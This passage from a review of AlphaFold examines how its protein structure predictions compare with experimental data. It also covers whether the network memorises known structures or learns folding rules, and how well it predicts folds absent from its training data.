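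CASP's organisers responded by focusing the 2026 round, CASP17, on what deep learning still does badly. For proteins, that meant membrane proteins, very large proteins, proteins with few known relatives, complexes, and proteins that change shape. At the conference in Rome at the end of November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place for single proteins, both in the combined score and in overall structural accuracy. Mao and Yang (2026) describe the team's method, EnsembleFold, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. EnsembleFold gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction engines side by side, and selects among the candidate structures, which addresses the weakness in selection that the 2024 assessors had criticised. Mao and Yang give ranks but not scores, so it is unclear whether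 accuracy has risen above the earlier plateau or only the ranking of teams has changed.

### Checking predictions against the raw data

CASP counts every difference from the laboratory's structure as the predictor's error, so it cannot show that a prediction is better than an experiment. But a structure in the PDB is partly an interpretation. X-rays give a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and a crystallographer builds a model of the protein to fit it. Where the map is blurred, the crystallographer may make a mistake that AlphaFold doesn't.

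Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 good crystallographic electron density maps. They made the maps without consulting the crystallographers' models in the PDB, but used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the predictions had an average correlation with the maps of 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the PDB models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

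Some of the error came from predictions that were slightly warped overall or had their domains at the wrong angle. When the team bent each prediction towards the laboratory's model, the correlation rose to 0.67, closing less than half the gap.

Proteins flex, so even two perfect experiments would not agree exactly. To measure the normal disagreement, the team compared pairs of PDB structures of the same protein, crystallized in two different ways.

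| Median or share | AlphaFold prediction against PDB structure | Two crystal forms of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone deviation (RMSD) | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Error in the distance between residues about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the map | 7% | 2% |

The backbone figures come from a larger set of 215 proteins, and the side-chain figures for AlphaFold leave out residues with a pLDDT below 70. Side chains matter in practice because they line the pockets where drugs bind. The papers describing the 102 structures mention 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold's side chains conflicted with the map for 7% of these too, so it was no more reliable for the residues that biologists cared about most.

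The comparison may be a little unfair to AlphaFold. *AlphaFold two years on* points out that the original laboratories had probably failed to solve its 215 proteins with the help of a similar known structure. The pairs of crystals, by contrast, were all high-resolution structures. The gap could well be smaller on easier proteins, but it is unlikely to vanish, because many separate measures show it.

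AlphaFold's own confidence scores are a useful guide to the errors, but not a guarantee. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far each residue was from its place in the PDB structure:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The median difference between matching residues in two crystal forms of the same protein was 0.3 Å. AlphaFold's most confident predictions were typically about twice that far off, and one in ten of those residues was badly misplaced. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins fall in this highest-confidence band, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the others probably lie in stretches with no fixed shape, where an experiment would not show a structure either.

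The team advised treating predictions as very useful hypotheses and checking by experiment any detail that matters. They also showed that predictions can help determine structures experimentally. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to compute a map, and crystallographers often supply the rest from a similar structure, which usually has to be within about 1.5 Å of the real one. AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for this in 208 of the 215 cases. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* reports that the median deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.7 Å when the researchers fed what they learned from the map back into AlphaFold and repeated the process. Two crystals of the same protein differ by only slightly less.

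Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution, gives less precise structures than crystallography, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes did better than NMR. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for two of three CASP14 targets, AlphaFold 2's blind predictions fitted the NMR measurements as well as or better than the structures experimenters had derived from them. For one of these two, researchers then used the prediction to reanalyse the data and arrived at a better structure. The prediction fitted less well for the third target, a protein that moves a great deal. These are only a few small proteins, but they are the best evidence that a prediction can be more accurate than an experiment.

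### What "superhuman" means here

Morris and colleagues give AlphaFold their highest performance rating because, they write, it predicts structures "above the level of the world's top scientists". They define lower levels by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a "competent" writer of English is at or above the median of people fluent in English. They say their ratings are approximate. They also leave open whether the humans in such comparisons should be allowed tools, and AlphaFold's rating depends almost entirely on that choice.

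Compared with people who have no tools, AlphaFold is superhuman, but so was every program that ever got a fold right in CASP. No unaided person can do the task, so AlphaFold can't be given a percentile among skilled adults. Morris and colleagues accept that doing something people cannot do at all counts as outperforming them. A pocket calculator also outperforms everyone at long division, yet their grid lists calculator software under "No AI". In this sense, "superhuman" is accurate but not very informative about discovery, since it would apply equally to a program that scored 40.

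Tests of general-purpose AI give some idea of how far broad knowledge alone can go. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Tong Zheng and colleagues (2026) had coding agents built on frontier models predict protein structures within fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases their accuracy fell sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Human experts would presumably struggle without databases too, so it seems fairer to let them use their tools. Morris and colleagues lean the same way on self-driving cars, which they would compare with drivers who have modern safety aids.

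If humans are allowed tools, the comparison is with the expert groups at CASP. AlphaFold 2 beat all of them in 2020, with about a third of the runner-up's backbone error, in a blind test whose rules it had no part in setting. This is the best case for calling it superhuman. It is also the most relevant to self-set goals, because a network trained towards a goal that people had fixed did better than a research community that had been free to choose its own methods and subgoals for 26 years. However, the other groups also entered software, and experts built DeepMind's entry too, so the comparison is only partly between people and a machine. The result most directly shows that one team's program was far better than everyone else's.

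That lead disappeared once everybody had AlphaFold. Twenty-five entries ranked above the AlphaFold 3 server in 2024, although the best was only 1.3 points ahead. People had improved the alignments, trimmed floppy ends from the sequences and generated many more candidates. Occasionally they used knowledge that the network did not apply. For example, programs tended to bend a long fibre from the tail of a virus, but one team knew that such fibres are normally straight, so it predicted the fibre in three overlapping pieces and joined them. Yet four of the top five entries were servers, and the Yang laboratory's server scored slightly higher than its human experts. For single proteins, people now contribute mainly by designing the pipeline and add little while it runs.

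Compared with laboratories, AlphaFold is superhuman in speed and quantity but not, in general, in accuracy. A crystallographer can show where a drug sits in a protein's pocket or how the protein looks under particular conditions, while AlphaFold 2 takes neither the drug nor the conditions into account. If AlphaFold made discoveries that people could not have made, they are more likely to lie in its 200 million predictions as a whole than in any single structure, because a laboratory could often have determined that structure more accurately.

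## Did it learn rules of protein structure or memorise known ones?

AlphaFold 2 does more than look up known structures, but it does not seem to have learned the physics of folding. Experiments on the trained network show that it can rank good and bad structures without any evolutionary evidence, probably by how well neighbouring parts of the protein fit together. It responds much less reliably to changes in the sequence, and some of the resulting predictions look like memorised structures.

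Critics usually call this kind of performance interpolation. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, methods that rely on alignments can interpolate between known protein structures, and perhaps extrapolate a little beyond them, but cannot accurately predict novel configurations. Jumper and Hassabis were more positive in *Nature Methods* in January 2022, describing AlphaFold as an amplifier of sparse experimental data. The two descriptions are compatible, because an amplifier also depends on its input. Neither explains what the network does with a new sequence, and at least three different procedures would fit both.

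### Three meanings of interpolation

The simplest procedure is retrieval. If $x$ is the new sequence and the training data pair each sequence $x_i$ with a structure $y_i$, retrieval predicts

$$f(x) = y_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i\ \text{similarity}(x, x_i)$$

perhaps with small adjustments. Homology modelling works roughly like this.

A network could also recombine known pieces. Proteins consist largely of helices, sheets and the turns between them, and unrelated proteins pack these together in some of the same ways. A network that had stored enough such pieces could join them into an arrangement that no training structure contains.

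The most ambitious possibility is a general function $E(x,y)$ that measures how badly any sequence $x$ fits any shape $y$. The prediction is then the shape with the lowest value:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_y\ E(x,y)$$

One such function from physics is the free energy, which a folding protein tends to minimise. A network that had learned to approximate it well should make correct predictions even for sequences and shapes unlike those in its training data.

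These procedures lead to different results when researchers tamper with the input or the network:

| What researchers do | Retrieval | Recombination | General function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer candidate structures for an unfamiliar protein, without an alignment | No useful ranking | Good ranking if bad candidates also look wrong close up | Good ranking |
| Make mutations that should unfold the protein | Same structure while the sequence still resembles the original | Small changes near the mutations, if any | A different structure or low confidence |
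| Gradually weaken the network | A wrong structure or nonsense | The least familiar pieces fail first | The least stable parts fail first |

The boundaries are not sharp. A function that works only for small neighbourhoods of a protein would behave much like recombination, so the practical question is how widely it holds.

### Ranking structures without an alignment

Predicting a structure from physics requires a function that gives the right shape the best score and a way to search an astronomical number of shapes for it. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned such a function and needed the alignment only for the search. They called the function an energy, meaning only a score that is best near the true structure and tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape.

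To test this, they took away the alignment and gave AlphaFold 2 a candidate structure, or decoy, in the place where it normally receives a template. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence and nearly all of its side chains, so that these could not give away the answer. AlphaFold 2 then produced a structure of its own, and they scored the decoy as

$$C = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output})$$

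The TM-score measures the similarity of two structures on a scale up to 1, and a value above 0.5 generally indicates the same fold. pTM is AlphaFold's estimate of the TM-score between its output and the true structure. The last factor, the TM-score between the decoy and the output, is necessary because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its output, which may differ from the decoy. For example, if pLDDT is 0.9 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and pTM is 0.8, a decoy that AlphaFold barely alters, with a TM-score of 0.95 to the output, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. If AlphaFold largely rebuilds the decoy and the TM-score is only 0.5, the decoy gets 0.36.

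The main test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared AlphaFold 2 with DeepAccNet, a neural network built to judge structures, and with the energy function of Rosetta, a long-established modelling program.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
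| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold 2 was given neither a decoy nor an alignment, its predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. It could usually pick out the right structure among the candidates but could not find it from the sequence alone. This is what we would expect if the network had learned to score structures but depended on the alignment to search for them.

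The results on the 133 proteins could still reflect retrieval. AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of them, and a sequence together with a decoy of roughly the right shape might be enough to retrieve the known structure. The second test makes this less likely. It used targets from CASP14, whose structures were newer than the training data, so AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised them, although its training data included relatives of some. For each target, the decoys were the 150 most accurate predictions from other groups' servers, and AlphaFold 2 chose among them better than any of the quality-assessment methods entered in the contest.

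One detail of the set-up suggests memorisation instead. AlphaFold 2 became overconfident in a decoy when its sequence was very similar to the target's, so Roney and Ovchinnikov blanked out the decoys' sequences. A template with a matching sequence is normally a structure of the same protein or a close relative, so the network seems to have learned to rely on such templates without checking them closely, as a retrieval system would.

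They also tried using the learned function to search for structures. They linked two copies of AlphaFold 2, one proposing structures and the other scoring them, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to improve the score. This raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with an ordinary run without an alignment. For others, the search got stuck on wrong structures in which AlphaFold 2 had low confidence. When they reversed the task and looked for sequences to fit a given backbone, 29.1% of the residues matched the natural protein's, about as many as with Rosetta.

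Gut and colleagues, in *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, likewise withheld the alignment and supplied good templates altered in various ways. AlphaFold 2 could interpret a template correctly only if the first carbon atom of each side chain was in a physically possible place, but it could repair some kinds of damage. They concluded that it had learned an energy function that works best for local interactions. This limits what the ranking experiment can show, because decoys with the wrong overall shape usually also contain badly packed regions, so a function that scored only small neighbourhoods could still rank them well.

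### Does it follow the path of a folding protein?

A network that had learned the physics of folding might pass through the same intermediate shapes as a real protein. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) looked for this in eight programs, using 170 proteins whose folding other laboratories had measured. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's staff supplied them with one series of intermediate structures for each protein.

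Ninety of the proteins fold in a single step, and the other 80 pass through an intermediate. Outeiral and colleagues checked whether each program's series of structures showed the same pattern. AlphaFold 2 was right 61% of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula using only chain length reached 66%.

They then compared the timing of the main folding event in the series with measured folding speeds. AlphaFold 2's correlation was −0.23. The sign was right, because later events should go with slower folding, but the correlation was weak, and with one series per protein they could not call it significant. Experiments had shown which parts form first in nine proteins, and for seven of them AlphaFold 2's intermediates bore little resemblance to the real ones. About a third of the structures it passed through also had atoms that overlapped impossibly.

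There is less evidence on AlphaFold 2 than on most of the other programs, which contributed up to 200 series per protein. The experimental record is also poor. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* describes how few data exist on the structures of intermediates, and results for the same protein can depend on temperature and acidity. Still, none of the programs did better than a formula that uses only a protein's length, which is a very weak baseline.

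However, the test does not distinguish memory from a learned energy function. An alignment lets AlphaFold 2 start close to the answer, so it need not follow the route of a chain that starts unfolded. A program with a perfect energy function could take the same shortcut and fail the same test. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues went further, arguing that AlphaFold recognises structures and does not compute them. This seems a fair description of the method, but recognising that a shape suits a sequence is what an energy function does, and AlphaFold 2 did it for CASP14 targets whose structures were not in its training data.

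Chang and Perez (2024) gave the best reply to the pathway test in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*. They removed the shortcut by running AlphaFold 2 without an alignment or templates, and fed each predicted structure back in as the starting point for the next prediction. For six small proteins, the series of structures agreed well with the intermediates known from experiments. In protein G, the hairpin at one end of the chain formed first, but in a mutant the hairpin at the other end did, a reversal that laboratory experiments had already found.

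Local contacts generally formed before distant ones. Chang and Perez treat this as a folding principle that AlphaFold 2 has learned, but any network whose scoring works best locally would probably build structures in that order. The reversal in protein G is more persuasive evidence, because that tendency would not explain why two nearly identical sequences take different routes.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Helices appeared earlier in the series and more firmly than in physical simulations. Artificially designed proteins often jumped straight to the final structure, even where Chang and Perez expected an intermediate. The proteins in the detailed analysis are also among the most thoroughly studied in biology, so AlphaFold 2 may have memorised their final structures. When the team extended the method to 7,418 proteins from the PDB, only a fraction folded correctly from the sequence alone.

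### Weakening the network's weights

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, damaged the network itself to see which parts of a prediction failed first. Mehta, an independent researcher in India, replaced the weights $W$ in the first few of the Evoformer's 48 blocks with

$$W' = \lambda\, G_\sigma(W)$$

where $G_\sigma$ slightly blurs each weight with its neighbours and $\lambda$ shrinks the result. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.75, and shrinking accounted for more than 99% of the change.

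The main test protein was ubiquitin, which has 76 residues and a well-studied folding process. Weakening between 4 and 20 blocks hardly affected the prediction, which stayed within 0.85 Å of the crystal structure. Weakening more blocks gradually broke up the predicted structure. Mehta divided the protein's internal contacts into three groups and tried 192 combinations of settings, of which 84 broke up all three groups. In all 84, the group that experiments had found least stable failed first. The most stable group, a hairpin packed against a helix, was never the first to fail and outlasted both others in 67.

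Random noise of the same total size tore the chain apart in 80% of runs, with a median of 25 broken bonds, whereas systematic weakening damaged it in 18% of runs, nearly always by stretching a single bond. Mild weakening also showed which parts of ubiquitin are flexible. The residues whose predicted positions varied most were generally those that moved most in a physical simulation, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89. These fell to between 0.66 and 0.79 after Mehta allowed for how deeply each residue is buried, so the tendency of a protein's surface to move more than its core explains only part of the agreement.

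Mehta argues that a damaged lookup table would return a wrong entry or garbage, whereas AlphaFold 2 lost its contacts in a physically sensible order. This is a good argument against simple retrieval, but a network that recombines memorised pieces could produce the same order. A piece like a hairpin packed against a helix would have appeared many times in training, and such a network would have stored it most firmly.

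Memorisation also remains possible, as Mehta accepts, because the PDB contains many structures of ubiquitin and its relatives. AlphaFold 2 has 93 million weights, enough to store many structures. If 132,000 training chains averaged 250 residues (an assumed figure), the positions of their central carbon atoms would take about 99 million numbers. Compression would greatly reduce the space needed, because many chains are near-copies of one another.

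The other two proteins gave less impressive results. Alpha-synuclein has no fixed structure, and each of AlphaFold 2's five separately trained networks produced a different range of shapes for it. For KaiB, which switches between two folds, all five networks stopped predicting their initial fold but never predicted the other. Whatever AlphaFold 2 has learned about alternative shapes therefore seems to depend on what the archive contained. Mehta also used much smaller alignments than usual, so that the weights would matter more, and does not know whether the effects would persist with alignments of normal size.

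One of the control experiments also bears on the ranking test. AlphaFold 2 sometimes still reported a pLDDT of 91 after random noise had broken the chain into pieces. Its confidence score is evidently not an independent check on whether a structure makes physical sense, and can be trusted only while the rest of the network is working normally.

### Changing the sequence

If AlphaFold had learned how a sequence determines a structure, large enough changes to the sequence should alter its predictions. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports testing this on AlphaFold 3 with 200 proteins. The predicted structures stayed the same after mutations to up to 40% of the residues, including mutations meant to destabilise the protein, and after deletion of 10%. They stayed the same even for small fold-switching proteins that experiments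 have shown to change shape in response to such mutations. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores identified its most accurate structure at most 35% of the time, and they correlated with the quality of the best available template in the training set.

When the mutations are mild, the unchanged prediction may well be correct, because natural relatives often differ at more than 40% of their positions and still share a fold. Destabilising mutations are a better test, but AlphaFold's experimental examples all came from proteins that had folded well enough for a laboratory to determine their structures, so its training did little to teach it to recognise such mutations. Low confidence would have been the best available response, but the preprint version, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, reports that the ranking score for the fold-switching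 proteins remained high up to the 40% level.

The alignment may also hide the effect of mutations. If the search still finds the original protein's relatives, their coevolution still points to the original structure. The predictions of ESMFold, a program from Meta that works from a single sequence, changed more in response to the mutations, which fits this explanation. The preprint does not establish whether those altered structures are correct. The 35% figure is also hard to interpret. AlphaFold 3 normally produces five structures per run. If the comparison used these, guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and choosing between five nearly identical structures matters little.

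If a prediction stays the same when a protein's sequence changes, it is only clearly wrong if an experiment shows that the structure did change. Makhatadze describes such a case in *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* A miscommunication in the laboratory had left a variant of the protein U1A with four unplanned substitutions, all of which introduced residues that can carry an electric charge. The variant contained at least twice as much helix as normal U1A and assembled in groups of three, whereas the normal protein stays single. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and two other programs all predicted a structure within 1 Å of the normal one. They placed two of the new residues deep in the protein's oily core, where burying a charge usually takes a lot of energy.

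This result covers only one protein, and measurements of helix content and assembly do not give the positions of atoms. But it is hard to dismiss, and the alignment cannot fully explain it because ESMFold, which does not use one, failed too. Makhatadze's university, RPI (2026), reported that every program he tested had overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. He recommends checking predictions with physical simulations.

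Other experiments have found that AlphaFold 2 does respond to mutations. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues controlling the fold‐switch* cites work by McBride and colleagues, who showed that AlphaFold 2 can predict the local effects of single mutations in several proteins, and by others who used carefully chosen mutations to switch its prediction for a few proteins from one fold to another. An automated search for damaging edits found that changing only three residues could substantially alter its predictions for CASP14 proteins. Its sensitivity to mutations is therefore uneven, since it can miss the expected effects of dozens of changes but overestimate the effect of three.

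A physical energy function probably would not behave like this, but a much simpler rule might. An abstract from the Lorne Proteins Conference (2026) reports that AlphaFold's choice between the two folds of a fold-switching protein sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The researchers used it to find mutations that make AlphaFold predict the wrong structure. In at least one case, AlphaFold seems to have relied on a memorised structure. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* found that, for the protein RfaH, the coevolutionary evidence pointed to a sheet throughout the calculation, but AlphaFold 2 finally predicted helices.

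### Which reading the probes favour

Recombination fits the evidence best, if it includes a learned score for how well neighbouring pieces fit together. Retrieval alone would not have let AlphaFold 2 choose so well among candidate structures for new CASP14 targets, and a general energy function should have penalised charged residues in the core of U1A. A score that works mainly on small neighbourhoods could explain both results, if the alignment supplies the overall arrangement. This would also explain why AlphaFold 2 usually fails without an alignment, and why the exceptions tend to be small proteins.

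This is still an inference from indirect tests, several of which used proteins that were probably in AlphaFold's training data. Researchers can test the limits of recombination more directly by removing whole classes of folds from that data and retraining the network.

If the inference is right, AlphaFold can predict arrangements that are new to science, but it builds them from pieces that experimenters had already found. The archive did not contain the rules for joining these pieces in any form a person could have looked up, and the network learned them under a fixed objective, so "amplifier" slightly understates what AlphaFold does.

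## Can it predict folds that were not in its training data?

AlphaFold 2's architecture can predict folds that were missing from its training data, but it does so less accurately and usually needs many related sequences. The clearest evidence comes from retraining the network after deleting whole groups of folds from the training data. AlphaFold's database also holds thousands of predicted folds that match nothing in the PDB, though little experimental evidence yet shows whether they are right.

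### What counts as a new fold

A protein can have a new sequence without having a new fold. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in human muscle, and leghaemoglobin, which carries it in the roots of bean plants, differ in most of their amino acids but fold in nearly the same way. A network trained on one of these structures could predict the other mostly correctly by adjusting the first. To test whether AlphaFold only interpolates, researchers therefore need proteins whose folds are also new.

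The simplest check for a new fold is to compare the structure with every known one and see whether any TM-score is above 0.5, the usual sign of a shared fold. Researchers also use classifications such as CATH, which sorts protein domains at four levels. Domains in the same class have a similar mix of helices and sheets. Those with the same architecture also arrange these helices and sheets similarly in space. Those with the same topology, the level closest to what biologists call a fold, also connect them in the same order along the chain. Domains in the same homologous superfamily also appear to share an ancestor.

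Lau, Bordin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, accept that no exact boundary separates a new fold from a very divergent version of an old one. Even the division into domains is disputable, because, as *Using evolutionary context to classify difficult protein folds* points out, criteria based on structural compactness and evolutionary conservation can divide the same protein differently.

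A further difficulty is that the PDB may already contain most natural folds. Experimenters now rarely find new ones, according to Drug Target Review's *Scientists discover extensive array of protein folds unexplored in nature*. Lau and colleagues divided the structures in AlphaFold's database into domains and linked nearly 80% of them to folds already in CATH. That figure is partly circular, since a network that wrongly predicted familiar folds for unfamiliar proteins would also produce a high number. But for about 171 million domains, more than half of the total, sequence comparison and the predicted structure indicated the same superfamily.

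If most natural folds are already known, new experimental structures will seldom provide a good test. Researchers can create a test by leaving some known folds out of the network's training data.

### Retraining without whole groups of folds

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested this with their open copy of AlphaFold 2, in the same project as the experiment with 1% of the structures. Their CATH-labelled data covered 1,385 topologies, 42 architectures and four classes. They picked 100 topologies at random, removed every chain that contained one, and kept one chain from each for testing. Then they trained new networks on all the remaining topologies, or on half, a tenth or a twentieth of them. They did the same with architectures, holding out five. For classes, they trained one network on mainly helical proteins and another on mainly sheet proteins, and tested both on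 domains rich in both helices and sheets. They turned off templates so that the networks could not receive the held-out structures as input.

They scored the results by lDDT, the measure that pLDDT estimates, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network trained on a twentieth of the topologies, about 2,000 chains, reached almost 0.6 on topologies that were not in its training data. A network trained on only one architecture also came close to 0.6 on others. For comparison, the first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest after training on more than 100,000 chains. The networks trained on only one class exceeded 0.7 on the mixed domains.

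These scores come from different test proteins, so they do not show which deletion reduced accuracy the most. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore ran all the networks on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a service that continually tests prediction programs. This set includes folds that were kept in the training data as well as folds that were removed from it.

| Folds left in the training data | Mean lDDT on the CAMEO set |
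|---|---|
| All topologies except the 100 removed | 0.806 |
| 50% of those topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |
| All architectures except the five removed | 0.795 |
| 50% of those architectures | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.586 |
| Mainly helical proteins only | 0.689 |
| Mainly sheet proteins only | 0.713 |

Halving the variety of folds in the training data hardly affected accuracy, but larger cuts lowered it. Having fewer examples explains only part of that loss, because a network trained on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Training on many different folds evidently helps, which gives some support to the interpolation view.

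Two proteins show what the class-restricted networks got wrong. The network trained on mainly helical proteins predicted the helices of a rice channel protein accurately, but in a human transport protein it failed to form proper sheets and added a small helix where none belonged. The network trained on sheets had the opposite problem. Neither network failed completely. The helix-trained network gave the sheet regions roughly the right shape, but not precisely enough for the standard program to recognise them as sheets.

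Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the network learns mostly from local patterns and depends fairly little on the overall fold. The network also learned local structure first, which fits this conclusion. After 1,000 training steps, its predictions for stretches of ten residues had an average GDT score above 50, while those for whole proteins were below 10. By step 3,000, the scores were about 90 for the short stretches and 70 for whole proteins.

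The retraining experiment has several limitations. The "mainly helical" proteins contained a few sheets, and the "mainly sheet" proteins contained a few helices. lDDT compares distances between residues that are fairly close together, so a prediction can score reasonably well even if its parts are packed together wrongly. The team also stopped training early, after about 7,000 steps, before such networks learn rarer structural elements or the energy function that Roney and Ovchinnikov had found in the finished AlphaFold 2. A full training run might improve predictions of unseen folds or make the network rely more on memorized folds.

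The alignments are a more serious complication because they still contained evolutionary evidence about the test proteins after a fold was deleted from the training structures. Programs older than AlphaFold could extract contacts from such evidence without training on any structures. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the architecture learns how alignments, rather than sequences, relate to structures.

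### New folds among the predictions

Several teams have searched AlphaFold's database for structures unlike any in the PDB, and stricter criteria leave far fewer of them. Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues grouped the predictions by shape in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (2023) and found 711,705 clusters with no similar PDB structure and no family annotation. These made up 31% of the clusters but only 4% of the proteins, because well-studied families tend to be large.

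Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, looked only at predictions with an average pLDDT above 90. They identified 290 probable new protein families, but a family is a group of related sequences and does not necessarily have a new fold. Their largest group of unexplained proteins, 4,889 bacterial sequences, was a new branch of a well-known superfamily of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

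They also trained a program to recognise local shapes that are rare or absent in the PDB, and it flagged 699,084 predictions. Many of these were fragments of known proteins, long repetitive chains, or proteins that fold properly only with a partner. The team described one clearly new fold, the β-flower, a shallow barrel of short strands with long loops that look like petals. It resembles a known domain, Tubby, but its strands are connected in a different order, and the team put both in the same group of related families.

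In a more systematic count, Lau and colleagues found about 73 million domains in clusters that they could not link to CATH. These could be new folds, distant relatives of known ones, or bad predictions. After filtering, 7,427 clusters remained that looked well folded and unlike any known domain. These clusters contain 483,732 domains, about 0.15% of those the team had classified. The team set aside another 6,433 clusters of highly symmetrical structures, including a propeller with 11 blades.

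New combinations of known domains are much more common than new folds. Lau and colleagues found 13,771 pairs of superfamilies whose domains touch within a single chain, and 10,701 of these pairs do not occur in CATH. When a pair was already known, AlphaFold usually placed the two domains as in the PDB. We would expect these results from a system that mostly recombines familiar parts, though evolution also largely recombines existing domains.

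There seems to be no published count of how many of the new folds have been confirmed by experiment. Lau and colleagues did no laboratory work, and Durairaj and colleagues tested function rather than structure. They predicted that one family with no confident match in the PDB was a bacterial toxin. When they put its genes into *E. coli*, the bacteria stopped growing, and a partner protein restored growth. The predicted structure had helped suggest what the protein did, so the result is some evidence that the prediction was useful, but the experiment did not determine the positions of any atoms. *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3* reports that AlphaFold 2 led to the discovery of a new domain in a coronavirus protein and that experiments then validated it, but a newly found domain can have a fold that was already known.

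Indirect evidence supports some of the new folds. AlphaFold 2 does not model zinc atoms, but many of the domains that Lau and colleagues examined for zinc binding had four suitable amino acids in the arrangement needed to hold one. A wrong fold would be unlikely to produce this arrangement.

However, more than a quarter of the 7,427 clusters consist of a single sequence, so no related sequences are available to support the prediction. AlphaFold's database also contains many duplicate sequences, and in 42% of the groups of identical sequences, at least two of the predicted structures differed by more than 1 Å, in one case by almost 65 Å. Lau and colleagues suspect that differences in the alignments are the cause. AlphaFold might therefore predict a new fold in one run but not in the next.

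AlphaFold's structures are also more regular than real ones. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, found that its backbone angles cluster too tightly around the ideal values. The difference averages about 0.2 Å in their matched set, which is too small to turn one fold into another. But this regularity is a reason to check especially regular structures, such as the symmetrical ones, by experiment.

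AlphaFold returned the coordinates of these folds along with those of 200 million other structures, and did not mark any of the folds as new. The researchers had to decide that novelty was worth looking for, define it, and write programs to find it.

### Proteins with few relatives

AlphaFold's weakness on proteins with few relatives is a different problem from fold novelty. Sahakyan, Mutz and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* that viral proteins involved in the arms race with their hosts change so fast that their sequences soon look unrelated, while their folds change only slightly. A viral protein can therefore be hard to predict even though its fold has been in the PDB for years. Newly evolved proteins also have few relatives, in their case because they have had little time to diversify.

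ESMFold does not need an alignment because it includes a protein language model that has already learned evolutionary patterns from many sequences. It is faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate. Sahakyan and colleagues cite a comparison in which AlphaFold 2 produced high-confidence structures for about 18% of the proteins for which ESMFold produced low-confidence ones.

The AlphaFold database originally left out viruses. SIB's *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins* announced in September 2026 that the database now included the first predicted structures for nearly 7,800 viral proteins. Coverage has improved a great deal, but nobody has been able to compare a protein's first predicted structure with an earlier one.

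CASP wanted its 2026 round to test prediction from weak evolutionary evidence, so it asked laboratories for proteins from viruses and parasites, proteins with shallow alignments, and complexes whose contact surfaces had evolved recently. The conference rankings that Mao and Yang reported do not give separate results for these targets, so they do not show whether predictions for them have improved. In a 2024 experiment, CASP required participating groups to use the organisers' alignments, which could have separated the quality of their networks from the quality of their searches for related sequences. Too few groups took part for Yuan and colleagues to learn much from the experiment.

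Artificially designed proteins have no natural relatives, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts them more easily than natural proteins when it is given no alignment. Chang and Perez saw it go straight to the final structure of several designed proteins. Designers tend to choose very regular sequences that strongly favour one shape, which probably helps. They also often use AlphaFold 2 to predict a candidate's structure from its sequence alone. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* counts a design as successful if the prediction is confident and within 2 Å of the intended backbone. If laboratories make only the candidates that pass such a filter, results on the proteins that exist may overstate how well AlphaFold 2 predicts designed proteins in general.

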